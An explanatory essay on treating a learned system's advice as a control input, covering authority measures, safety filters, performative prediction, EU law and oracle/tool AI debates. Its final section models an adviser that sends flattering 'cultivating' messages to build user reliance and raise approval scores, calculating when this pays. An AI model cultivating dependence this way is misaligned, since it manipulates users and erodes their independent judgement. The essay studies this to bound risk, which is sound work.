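# When a Learned System's Advice Acts as a Control Input, and How to Bound Its Authority

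## Advice, control inputs and authority

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Many learned systems cannot act directly. They forecast electricity demand, score loan applications or propose the next step in a repair. Their output is *advice*: a recommendation, prediction, score or proposed action that a person or another machine may accept, change or reject.

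Advice has consequences once people and machines act on it. When a dispatcher starts a generator because a forecast is high, the forecast partly determines what the grid does next. Engineers have long analyzed inputs like this with control theory, the study of how to steer something whose condition changes over time. Here, it can help estimate how much damage a bad output could do before anything stopped it.

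### The control loop

Control theory starts from the *state* of a system, the numbers that describe its condition at a given moment in enough detail to work out what can come next. For a car these might be position and speed. An *input* is a quantity that a controller sets, such as the pressure on the brake. A *disturbance* is an influence that the controller does not set, such as a gust of wind. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns all of these into the next state. With time cut into steps, the rule reads

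x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

where x is the state, u the input, w the disturbance and f the dynamics. In words: the state one step from now depends on the state now, the input now and the disturbance now. *Feedback* closes the loop, because the controller measures x(t) before it chooses u(t), and then measures again. Without feedback every gust would push the car a little further off its line and nothing would push it back.

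*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies the linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where A and B are fixed matrices. The controller receives predictions of future disturbances w(t), possibly from a black-box model, and must determine how much to rely on them.

Here, a *control input* is a quantity that some party can set and that helps determine a system's next state. Rain helps determine the level of a reservoir, but it isn't a control input because nobody can set it. A dial with a cut cable isn't one either, because setting it has no effect on the system.

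Advice a(t) affects the control input u(t) through g, which is whatever turns advice into action and might be an operator, a cable or a few lines of software. Then u(t) = g(x(t), a(t)), and the advice's authority depends on how strongly g responds to a. *Realised authority* is how much the action taken changes when the advice changes and everything else stays the same. *Permitted authority* is the most that the design lets advice change the action, whatever the advice is. Finding realised authority takes a test, but an engineer can sometimes read permitted authority off a drawing.

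### One tank, with and without an operator

Take a water tank whose level must stay between an upper mark, where it overflows, and a lower mark, where the pipes it feeds run dry. Time goes in steps of a minute. A valve connects the tank to a supply main and to a drain, and can raise or lower the level by at most 6 cm a minute. A separate pump can raise or lower it by at most 10 cm a minute. The pump follows a simple rule based on a float gauge. Engineers have checked the rule and the gauge, and neither depends on a learned model. Rain and the town's demand for water are the disturbance. With v for the valve's contribution and p for the pump's, the dynamics are plain addition:

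x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t) + p(t) + w(t), with v between −6 and +6 and p between −10 and +10.

A learned model takes in the weather forecast and past demand, and every minute it outputs a number for the valve, such as +4.

When an operator sits between the model and the valve, she reads +4 on a screen, checks the gauge and the sky, and sets the valve to 4, sets it to 2, or leaves it alone. Had the screen shown −4, she might have called the maintenance desk instead of opening the drain. Because she uses her own judgement, a change in the advice has much less effect on the valve, and the model's realised authority is small. If a cable from the model to the valve's motor replaces the operator, the same +4 raises the level by 4 cm, and a −4 would have lowered it by 4 cm. The model and its accuracy are unchanged, but its realised authority now spans the full range of the valve.

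Putting a person in the middle often lowers realised authority, by an amount that depends on the person and the day, but it does not change permitted authority. The cable permits any value from −6 to +6. The operator permits the same range unless a mechanical stop or a rule she cannot waive limits her, because nothing else in the design prevents her from copying the screen every time. She may do so on a night shift, after some months of good advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) puts the two cases on one scale, from 0 for an adviser whom nobody follows to 1 for what amounts to a direct agent acting through the human.

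Google has used learned systems both to recommend cooling settings in its data centres and to set them directly. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe a system from 2016 that recommended settings to staff, who vetted and implemented them. The staff found this too much work and asked whether they could get the savings without it. In 2018 Google let its system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system computes an action from thousands of sensor readings, and a local controller checks the action against its own constraints before carrying it out. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings as a result. The system's realised authority therefore rose even though Google had reduced its permitted authority. MIT Technology Review's *Google just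 gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% under the recommendation system, while Gasparik and colleagues report roughly 30% under direct control. These figures come from different periods and operating ranges, so they are only weak evidence that the narrower range reduced savings.

The name given to an output does not reliably show whether it is advice or a control input. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "setpoint recommendations" for the target values, such as water temperatures, that a learned controller produced for the chillers at two commercial sites. When the controller was in charge of a site, the building management system ran safety checks on these recommendations, altered them if necessary and passed them to the equipment. The training system for air-separation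 plants in *Shadow operator* (2023) includes both roles. Its advisor suggests the next settings on request while the operator does all the work, and its supervisor can be given the controls by the operator and later hands them back.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, distinguishes "passive" systems that make recommendations from active ones "directly influencing control". The agencies urge caution with active systems because problems can grow before an operator notices them.

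### Having a way back

The tank's pump is a *trusted fallback*, meaning a simple, checked controller or procedure that can act without the advice. Google's fallback is the set of on-site rules that the plant returns to when staff leave AI mode. A fallback's independence matters as much as its simplicity. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) counts a safety barrier as independent only if its actuation does not rely on the learned policy, as with a mechanical interlock or a safety-rated stop.

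A fallback helps only if it starts in time. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the trusted fallback can still keep the system safe, and it is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't yet broken the only rule, which is not to hit the wall, but no brake can save it. Better brakes would enlarge the recoverable set, so the set depends on both the system and the fallback. Perhaps the easiest case is in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), where an aircraft that is stationary on the ground, with a fallback of doing nothing, stays safe however wrong its position estimate becomes.

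The *reachable set* contains every state that the system could enter under some permitted sequence of inputs. It grows with the time allowed and with the range of the inputs. If the pump stands idle and no water enters or leaves by other routes, one minute of advice can put the water level anywhere within 6 cm of where it started. A designer wants to know whether every state that bad advice could reach before the fallback takes hold lies inside the recoverable set. Delay in switching to the fallback adds to the states that bad advice could reach. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists enough lead time to cover slow sensors and the changeover itself among the requirements for safe switching.

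A *safety filter* makes this check while the system runs. It passes on an advised action if the system would stay recoverable, and replaces it otherwise. Hobbs and colleagues open with a case from May 2016 in which the unreliable source was human. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system, which did not need to identify why the pilot's commands had become bad, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

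*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing filters work like a switch. A *trust weight* allows partial influence, using a number from 0 (ignore the advice) to 1 (follow it fully). If the fallback would leave the tank's valve at 0 and the advice is +4, a weight of 0.5 gives +2. A fixed weight reduces the influence of good and bad advice equally, regardless of how close the tank is to overflowing.

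### Accuracy, influence and reversibility

Whether advice is safe depends on whether it is right, how much it changes the action, and whether anyone can undo the harm when it is wrong. People often judge safety by accuracy alone, which addresses only the first of these.

The influence of advice is how much an action would change if the advice were different. It can be measured without knowing the advice's accuracy, which is how close the advice is to the truth. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a forecast, saw an AI's number and then made a final forecast. The fitted weight on the AI's number was 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for a personal one, so a number ten units higher would go with a final forecast roughly six units higher. These estimates are imprecise. The interval for the company's AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79, and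 a measure that averages over participants puts the personal AI at only 0.41. But with any such weight, an error in the AI's number affects the final forecast in the same way as a correct number does.

Changing how advice is displayed can also alter its influence without making people better at spotting mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares a plain display of AI advice with richer ones that add explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The share of trials in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the plain display to 66.9% with the richest. The gain came from people following correct advice more often, with no detectable change in how often they caught errors. Across all displays, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those cases. That proportion is weaker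 evidence of poor judgement than it looks, since correct advice may have been more common than wrong advice. One test for excessive reliance in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) is whether people accept a system's suggestions more often than the system is correct, which requires measuring both rates.

Advice can also be harmful when the diagnosis behind it is accurate. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the firm Refiant and Imperial College London, grades an industrial model's diagnosis separately from the action it proposes. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor that generates its own heat, then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. Another model may have an incomplete diagnosis but correctly recommend holding steady and checking the instruments. The framework so far covers two plant profiles,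 so it is better evidence that diagnosis and action can be graded separately than that one is often right when the other is wrong. It also includes a useful rule that a model's authority may narrow when the evidence degrades, but cannot widen because the model's output includes a claim that it needs more.

Whether an error can be reversed depends on what the action affects downstream. If bad advice leaves the tank 5 cm low, the pump can put the water back. If the tank overflows into a basement full of switchgear, the switchgear stays ruined even after the pump restores the level. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI agents in power systems, makes the physical irreversibility of an error a separate criterion for deciding where a human must approve an agent's actions, alongside the human's reaction time. An error in rescheduling generators during the day can be partly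 corrected in the next cycle, but nobody can withdraw a signed market commitment.

### Assuming the worst without suspecting anyone

Advice is *untrusted* when it carries no guarantee, so the analysis must allow for the worst output the source could give. An untrusted model may still be excellent. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, credit neural networks with superhuman performance at some tasks but treat them as "untrustworthy by definition".

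Analysing a water-level model as though an enemy had written its outputs is useful mostly because it avoids having to treat each cause of bad outputs separately. The tank's model might be wrong because it learned from dry years and a flood comes. Someone might tamper with its weather feed; Nesti and colleagues note that input changes too small for a person to see can make a network give a wrong output with high confidence. Or the model might have misaligned aims, meaning that it pursues something other than what its owners want. For instance, training that rewarded low water bills could produce a model that keeps the tank too empty. These causes call for different remedies, and it would be hard to estimate how likely each one is. But they all reach the tank as a sequence of numbers for the valve, so a proof that the level stays safe for every sequence of numbers between −6 and +6 covers them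 all, including causes nobody has thought of. Guarantees for safety filters have this form. Hobbs and colleagues state theirs for any primary controller, human or machine, and *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines a filter whose parts together keep the system safe for every task policy, provided it starts from a certified state.

An average error rate does not distinguish errors that cancel from errors that accumulate. Suppose the model's advice is off by 3 cm a minute. If the errors fall randomly on either side, they partly cancel and the level wanders. If a stuck sensor makes every error point upwards, the level climbs, even though the average size of the error is the same. The "adversary" in such proofs largely stands for a run of errors that all point the wrong way, which can happen without malice. Li and colleagues let both the disturbances and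 the predictions take adversarial values, on the grounds that predictions from black-box models come without any measure of their uncertainty.

Under this assumption, a designer who guards against every sequence will sometimes block good advice. A poor fallback makes this worse. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that a filter with an ineffective fallback has to intervene often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. With a strong pump and a roomy tank, guarding against every sequence may block almost no good advice.

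The bound holds for any advice, but it also relies on assumptions about the dynamics, the size of the disturbances and the working of the pump. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model of the system is void when the real system departs from it significantly. If an attacker falsifies only the weather feed, the result is bad advice and the bound still holds. If the attacker can also falsify the float gauge that starts the pump, the trusted fallback acts on false readings, and the bound does not cover that case, however tightly the valve's 6 cm a minute is limited.

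## When an output counts as a control input

People don't put limits on an output they regard as mere information. The water tank model's output is easy to recognize as a control input because anyone can follow the cable from the model to the valve. A credit score on a bank clerk's screen or a route on a driver's phone is harder to classify, and people disagree about whether to call these control.

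### Influence, discretion and degree

On what might be called the *influence view*, any output that reliably changes what people or machines do is a control input, whoever makes the final choice. The best argument for this view is that control theory places no restriction on what lies between an input and the next state. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, analyzes attacks on learning programs this way, including one on a program that repeatedly picks among several options and learns from the resulting rewards. The attacker changes each reward r to r + u before the program receives it. The program still makes every choice by its own rule, but Zhu treats u as the control input, the program's running estimates as part of the state, and its learning rule as part of the dynamics. By the same reasoning, a clerk who reacts to scores in a regular way is part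 of the dynamics, and the score is an input.

Zhu's paper does not take the step from programs to clerks, and one of the limitations Zhu lists matters more once a person is involved. The framework mostly leaves out game theory, so the learner does not reason about what the attacker is trying to do. A clerk can, and she may notice that the scores have become odd and stop using them.

The *discretion view* holds that advice differs in kind from control because the recipient can reject it. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) considers a principal, the person or institution that owns a decision, who pays for advice. For example, a company that wants to migrate a production system might receive plans, forecasts and caveats from several providers. It can reject any of them, combine them, or add its own constraints. The discretion view also fits the fact that advice is supposed to have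 influence, since advice that never changed a decision would be worthless. Della Penna therefore allows advice to affect the decision, and worries instead about an adviser's report affecting the evaluation that sets the adviser's own pay.

Engineers often talk in line with the discretion view. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong language model that guides a cheaper one "without taking control", but selective use of its guidance raised success on a set of software tasks from 18% to 48%.

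The *degree view* treats advice's control over an action as a quantity that someone should measure. Della Penna's mathematics fits this view rather well, even though the paper's language favours discretion. Della Penna measures the unwanted influence on an adviser's evaluation by total variation, the largest difference that a change of report makes to the probability of any result. If this leakage is ε and a change in the evaluation can alter the payment by at most L, the adviser's financial advantage from being truthful shrinks by at most 2Lε. For instance, if L is €100 and ε is 0.05, the loss is at most €10. The design therefore draws a sharp line between permitted and forbidden influence, but the amount of forbidden influence that leaks through is a matter of degree.

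### Oracles and tools

Researchers on advanced AI had a version of this dispute well before language models were in wide use. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that considerable problems of control remain even under this restriction. A companion abstract, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists traps, social engineering and people "simply becoming dependent" on the oracle as risks. Dependence is notable because it requires no hostile intent from the oracle. The abstract still calls oracles strictly safer than general AIs.

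Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the discretion view its best-known form in 2012. His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent. Tools and agents both calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given the available data. The tool then displays A with a summary of the calculation, while the agent carries A out. He argued that a tool has no motive to trick its user, so tools would be far safer. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits him with coining the term and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, wrote a response.

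In the notation of the control loop, Karnofsky's tool and agent produce the same advice a and differ only in g, which turns advice into action. This difference is real, but its size depends on the user. A driver in an unfamiliar city who takes every turn on the screen carries out the advice almost as automatically as an agent would. Advice can also cause harm without any motive to deceive, since a route planner with no aims can still send a lorry under a low bridge.

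Much of Gwern's reply to Karnofsky, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is about why people will remove the human step. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed, so a competitor without the person wins. Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. Human players at first chose most of the moves, and later picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. This is good evidence that the right to reject advice can lose its value, at least in a game where the programs had become stronger than the people. The chess example doesn't show that a tool controls anything while a competent person is still checking it. Gwern also doubts that the checking is reliable, since a summary can leave out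 the one drawback the user would have cared about, and users check less as they come to trust a tool.

Gwern's remarks on traffic are a stronger objection to the discretion view. Route advice is meant for countless drivers to act on, and when they do, the traffic changes. Gwern even calls the drivers "appendages" of the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app recommends a side street to 1,000 drivers an hour, that 30% of them follow the recommendation, and that none would have used the street otherwise. Each driver is free, and an observer could not predict what any one of them will do. But if they decide independently, the street gets close to 300 extra cars nearly every hour, because individual choices average out. The street's residents, who never had a chance to reject the app's advice, would reasonably say that the app sets the traffic on their street.

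Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, revive the oracle idea by proposing a "Scientist AI". One component would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is true. They break agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree, and claim that removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control. The Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only actions would be to output probabilities. Ideally, each question would have a single correct probability under the system's theories, leaving no room to pick an answer for its effect on the reader, but in practice the network would only approximate it. The paper is a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying methods have so far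 been tried only on small, specialised theories.

Even if the plan succeeds, a system without goals can have a great deal of authority. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers. This would in effect restore Karnofsky's second step. They also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1%, raising the estimate from 0.9% to 1.1% is enough to stop the action, which makes the estimate a clear control input.

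### Changing the advice and nothing else

The degree view needs a way to measure realised authority, and the definition already suggests one, a counterfactual test that changes only the advice. Take a reviewer who decides whether to approve or deny applications after seeing a model's advice. In an invented trial, she denies 95% of files when the advice is "deny", and 10% of the same files when the advice is "approve". Her realised authority figure, meaning the authority that the advice has through her, is

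0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

A result of 0 would mean that the advice made no difference, and 1 that it determined every decision. For a two-way choice like this one, the result is also the total variation distance between her decisions under the two kinds of advice, which is the same sort of measurement that Della Penna applies to an adviser's pay.

The test compares decisions on the same files under different advice, but a reviewer can't judge one file twice without remembering it, so a tester would usually assign the advice at random. Half of a large batch gets "deny" and half gets "approve", regardless of what the model recommended. Because the split is random, the halves contain similar files. Ordinary records are a poor substitute because a model that always gives the same file the same score never produces the comparison the test needs. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*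 (2022) frames the problem in causal terms. A person's characteristics affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction, so measuring the prediction's effect requires separating the two paths.

Many organisations would instead look at the agreement rate, which is how often the reviewer's decision matches the advice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 files clearly deserve denial, and the model recommends denying exactly those. The table gives invented results for four reviewers and assumes that the last two reviewers' rates are the same for every kind of file.

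| Reviewer | Denials if all advice is "deny" | Denials if all advice is "approve" | Realised authority | Agreement in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the screen | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Reads only the file | 20% | 20% | 0 | 100% |
| Leans on the advice | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | 91% |
| Distrusts the model and does the opposite | 10% | 95% | −0.85 | 6% |

How often a reviewer agrees with the advice doesn't show how much the advice controls the decision. A reviewer who never looks at the advice can agree with it as often as one who copies it, and more often than one who leans on it. Low agreement doesn't rule out control. Someone who could set the advice would have as much power over a contrarian, who does the opposite of what it recommends, as over a reviewer who leans on it, because they could reverse the advice they sent.

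The test has three weaknesses. First, its result is an average, so a figure of 0.2 might mean that advice slightly affects every file, or that it decides a fifth of them and has no effect on the rest. That fifth may well be the borderline cases, where an applicant most needs a second opinion. Second, the figure describes the reviewers during the week of the trial, and is weak evidence about the following year, when they may rely on the model more. Third, the test as I have described it measures only the effect on the decision, but some advice also changes the thing it is about.

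### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. In their opening example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely. The estimate has this effect even though it isn't an instruction to the borrower, who may never see it.

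When people act on a model's output, the data depend on the model in use, whereas in ordinary machine learning a developer looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data gives back the same model.

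The paper's worked example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and it translates easily to lending. The numbers here are invented, and unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. Borrowers fall into two groups of equal size. If the bank forecast a 50% default rate for everybody, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. For each percentage point the bank raises its forecast for the riskier group above 50%, it charges that group more, and the group's default rate rises by a quarter of a point. For each point it lowers its forecast for the safer group below 50%, it charges that group less, and the default rate falls by a quarter of a point.

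A model trained on the old data forecasts 70% for the riskier group. The bank acts on that forecast, which is 20 points above 50%, so defaults rise by 5 points to 75%. The model now looks too optimistic. Retrained on the new data, it forecasts 75%, and 76.25% default. Further rounds bring the forecast closer to the value f that reproduces itself:

f = 70 + 0.25 × (f − 50), which gives f ≈ 76.7%.

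At this stable point the bank forecasts that 76.7% of the group will default, and 76.7% do. The bank's use of the model causes nearly 7 percentage points of that default rate. An accuracy audit would not reveal this effect, because it would compare forecasts with outcomes and find no error.

The bank can achieve a smaller error than the stable model's by forecasting 90%. Then 80% of the riskier group default, so the forecast is wrong by 10 points, but its average squared error is 0.170, against 0.179 at the stable point, because outcomes are easier to predict as they get closer to certain. Perdomo and colleagues call this model, which has the smallest error after deployment, the *performative optimum*. Anyone who picked a model purely for that accuracy would choose this one, although it drives more of the riskier borrowers into default. Gwern's essay lists a similar worry about oracles, that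 a question becomes easier to answer if the world becomes simpler. In the lending example, an objective that rewards small errors is enough to cause this, without any planning by the model.

Some forecasts have no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. A road behaves like this if every driver avoids it after a forecast of congestion and takes it otherwise. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how strongly the error curve bends upwards, and β bounds how sharply its slope can change. In the lending example, each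 retraining cuts the remaining distance to the stable point to a quarter.

So ε measures for a whole population roughly what realised authority measures for a single reviewer. The paper's experiment doesn't establish the value of ε in real lending, because it combines real credit records with an assumed rule for how applicants respond to the model.

Whether a deployed system changes behaviour has to be found out case by case, though some papers come close to treating all prediction about people as control. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that performative predictions occur whenever a prediction concerns people. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) uses a finer scale from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who distinguished three kinds of model: those that people merely use, those that change behaviour, and those that make the world resemble them. The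 lending model is of the third kind, while the road forecast changes behaviour in a way that makes the forecast false. The same paper claims that every deployed learning system at least changes behaviour. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, because the reviewer who has the advice on her screen reads only the file.

Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts by having the Scientist AI predict as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. In the lending example, that would roughly mean forecasting a 70% default rate for the riskier group however often anyone retrained the model. This removes any gain from pushing outcomes towards the forecast. But a bank that reads the forecast will still raise its interest rates, and 75% of the group will default. The forecast is correct for a world in which nobody uses it, but it still influences outcomes in this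 one.

### Where European law draws the line

A number isn't enough for courts, which have to answer yes or no. The main European provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" appears to favour the discretion view, since a company could avoid the article by adding a clerk after the model.

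The EU Court of Justice ruled out one version of that escape in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, which usually lacks the information the agency has.

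The Court put no figure on "strongly" and relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The counterfactual test also requires the rate at which banks would have refused the same applicants with a high score, which the finding doesn't give. A bank that reads bank statements closely might refuse most of these applicants anyway. I suspect the missing rate would have supported the Court, because lenders usually buy scores to avoid reading statements closely, but the judgment doesn't establish this.

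In February 2025 the Court returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), after a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough. An acceptable explanation might show how far different personal data would have changed the result. This test is also counterfactual, but it concerns the effect of the applicant's data on the score, whereas *SCHUFA* concerned the effect of the score on the lender's decision.

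Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision with human involvement still counts as solely automated unless that involvement is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. The draft kept the word "solely", so the question of how much a person has to contribute remains.

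Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include systems that score people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

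Article 14 protects the ability to reject advice, which is the test under the discretion view, but a system can have almost any level of realised authority over someone who has that ability. For example, the reviewer with a figure of 0.85 could have overridden the advice on every file. Article 6 of the same Act is closer to the degree view because it exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exemption.

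### The three views against the cases

The discretion view works best for the company choosing among migration plans. The company has rival proposals, its own engineers, and time to compare them, so it has a fair chance of rejecting a bad plan from one provider. The view works badly for *SCHUFA*, where the lender had the same formal right to reject but, the German court found, almost never used it against a low score. It also helps little with the side street and the lending forecast, because the people affected aren't the ones with the discretion. In the cases where the view works, the protection comes from a principal who has independent information and acts on it, and a formal right to refuse protects people much less without that.

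The influence view easily accounts for *SCHUFA*, the traffic and the guardrail, but it is too broad. A tide table reliably affects when ships leave harbour, yet it would be odd to demand a safety filter for it. The view also leaves the threshold for "reliably" undefined. The 30% of drivers who follow the app might not count as reliable individually, but the traffic flow they produce together is very regular.

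The degree view handles all of these cases, but it needs data that may be hard to get. A bank can't ethically give real applicants random false scores. It could run the trial on old files, or compare applicants whose scores fall just above and just below its cut-off, who should otherwise be similar. If the bank refuses 98% of those just below and 8% of those just above (again, invented figures), the score's realised authority near the cut-off is 0.90. This comparison doesn't measure the score's authority over applicants far from the cut-off. The view also sets no threshold, so a court or regulator would still have to decide whether 0.4, for example, is a lot.

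I think the degree view is the right one for someone who wants to limit harm from untrusted advice, but a worst-case analysis must use permitted authority. The reviewer, like the tank's operator, permits the full range even if the value measured in last month's trial was 0.2. An easy precaution is to treat an output as a control input whenever some path leads from it to an action that matters, and to use measurements to decide how much effort to put into the limits. The tide table has such a path too, but it needs very little limiting because harbour pilots check the depth themselves.

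## How advice gains control through the people who follow it

The realised authority of advice can grow after the trial that measured it, because people may come to check the advice less. Oberman models this drift when the adviser's own messages help cause it, and works out which limits still guarantee anything in the worst case.

In the paper's everyday example, a person asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later, she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone, though she still wants to go to the same places.

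### Reliance as part of the state

The model tracks the *influence coefficient* ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. (The symbols ε and γ in this model are unrelated to those in the condition for stable retraining.) In each round the person does what the adviser's message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The probabilities for the next state are therefore a mixture:

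x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) · T₀(x(t)) + ε(t) · D(x(t), m(t))

Here T₀ gives the probability of each next state when she acts on her own, D gives it when she complies with the message m, and ~ means "has this distribution".

The influence coefficient differs from a trust weight. If the tank's operator has an ε of 0.5 and the screen shows +4, she sets the valve to +4 half the time and uses her own judgement the other half. A trust weight of 0.5, with a fallback of 0, would give +2 every time.

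Most analyses of advice would treat ε as a constant. Oberman lets it change from round to round:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) · ε(t) + η(m(t)) · (1 − ε(t))

The number δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η(m) is how strongly the message m builds reliance. Because η multiplies 1 − ε, the part of her behaviour that is still independent, growth slows as ε approaches 1. Suppose she follows the advice 20% of the time (ε = 0.2), loses 1% of her reliance each round, and receives a message with an η of 0.05. Her new ε is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.238. If every message had the same η, ε would settle at η/(η + δ), or about 0.83.

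This equation doesn't include the quality of the advice. Engaging or flattering messages have a high η whether or not they are right. A message such as "Good plan, you have a real feel for this, check with me again tomorrow" can also have a high η, even though it recommends what the person was about to do and so changes nothing today.

### When building reliance pays

Oberman supposes that the adviser's score each round is the user's approval, and that the adviser can send two kinds of message. An *answer* is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A *cultivating* message is engaging but slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by c points that round, and it builds reliance at rate η. Reliance itself raises approval, because a user who defers second-guesses the same answer less. Oberman therefore adds αε to each round's score, where α is the extra approval that full reliance would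 bring.

Cultivating then means giving up points now for points later, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much later rounds count. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a point earned k rounds from now is worth γ^k points today. At γ = 0.95, a point 14 rounds away is worth about half a point, and one point per round forever adds up to 20 points.

Take a user who starts with no reliance. One cultivating message costs c and raises ε by η from the next round, which adds αη to that round's score. In each later round the benefit shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ as reliance fades, and by a factor of γ because of discounting. The total return is

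αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Setting the return equal to c and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

An adviser that maximises its score always answers if γ is at or below the threshold γ*, and cultivates at least once if γ is above it. The threshold is higher when a cultivating message loses more score, and lower when the bonus for reliance is larger or the message builds reliance faster.

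In the paper's example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance never fades, so γ* = 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.95, the first cultivating message gives up 0.1 and eventually gains 0.19. The best policy is to cultivate for 64 rounds and then answer forever. By then ε is about 0.474, which leaves too little independence for another cultivating message to gain back the 0.1 it gives up. At γ = 0.99, the best policy keeps cultivating until ε reaches about 0.90.

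The result changes if every session has a fixed length and ε resets to zero afterwards. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the opening round gains 0.0973 over the 14 later rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 lost by sending it. In a 16-round session it gains 0.1020. The optimal adviser therefore cultivates in a 16-round session but never in a 15-round one.

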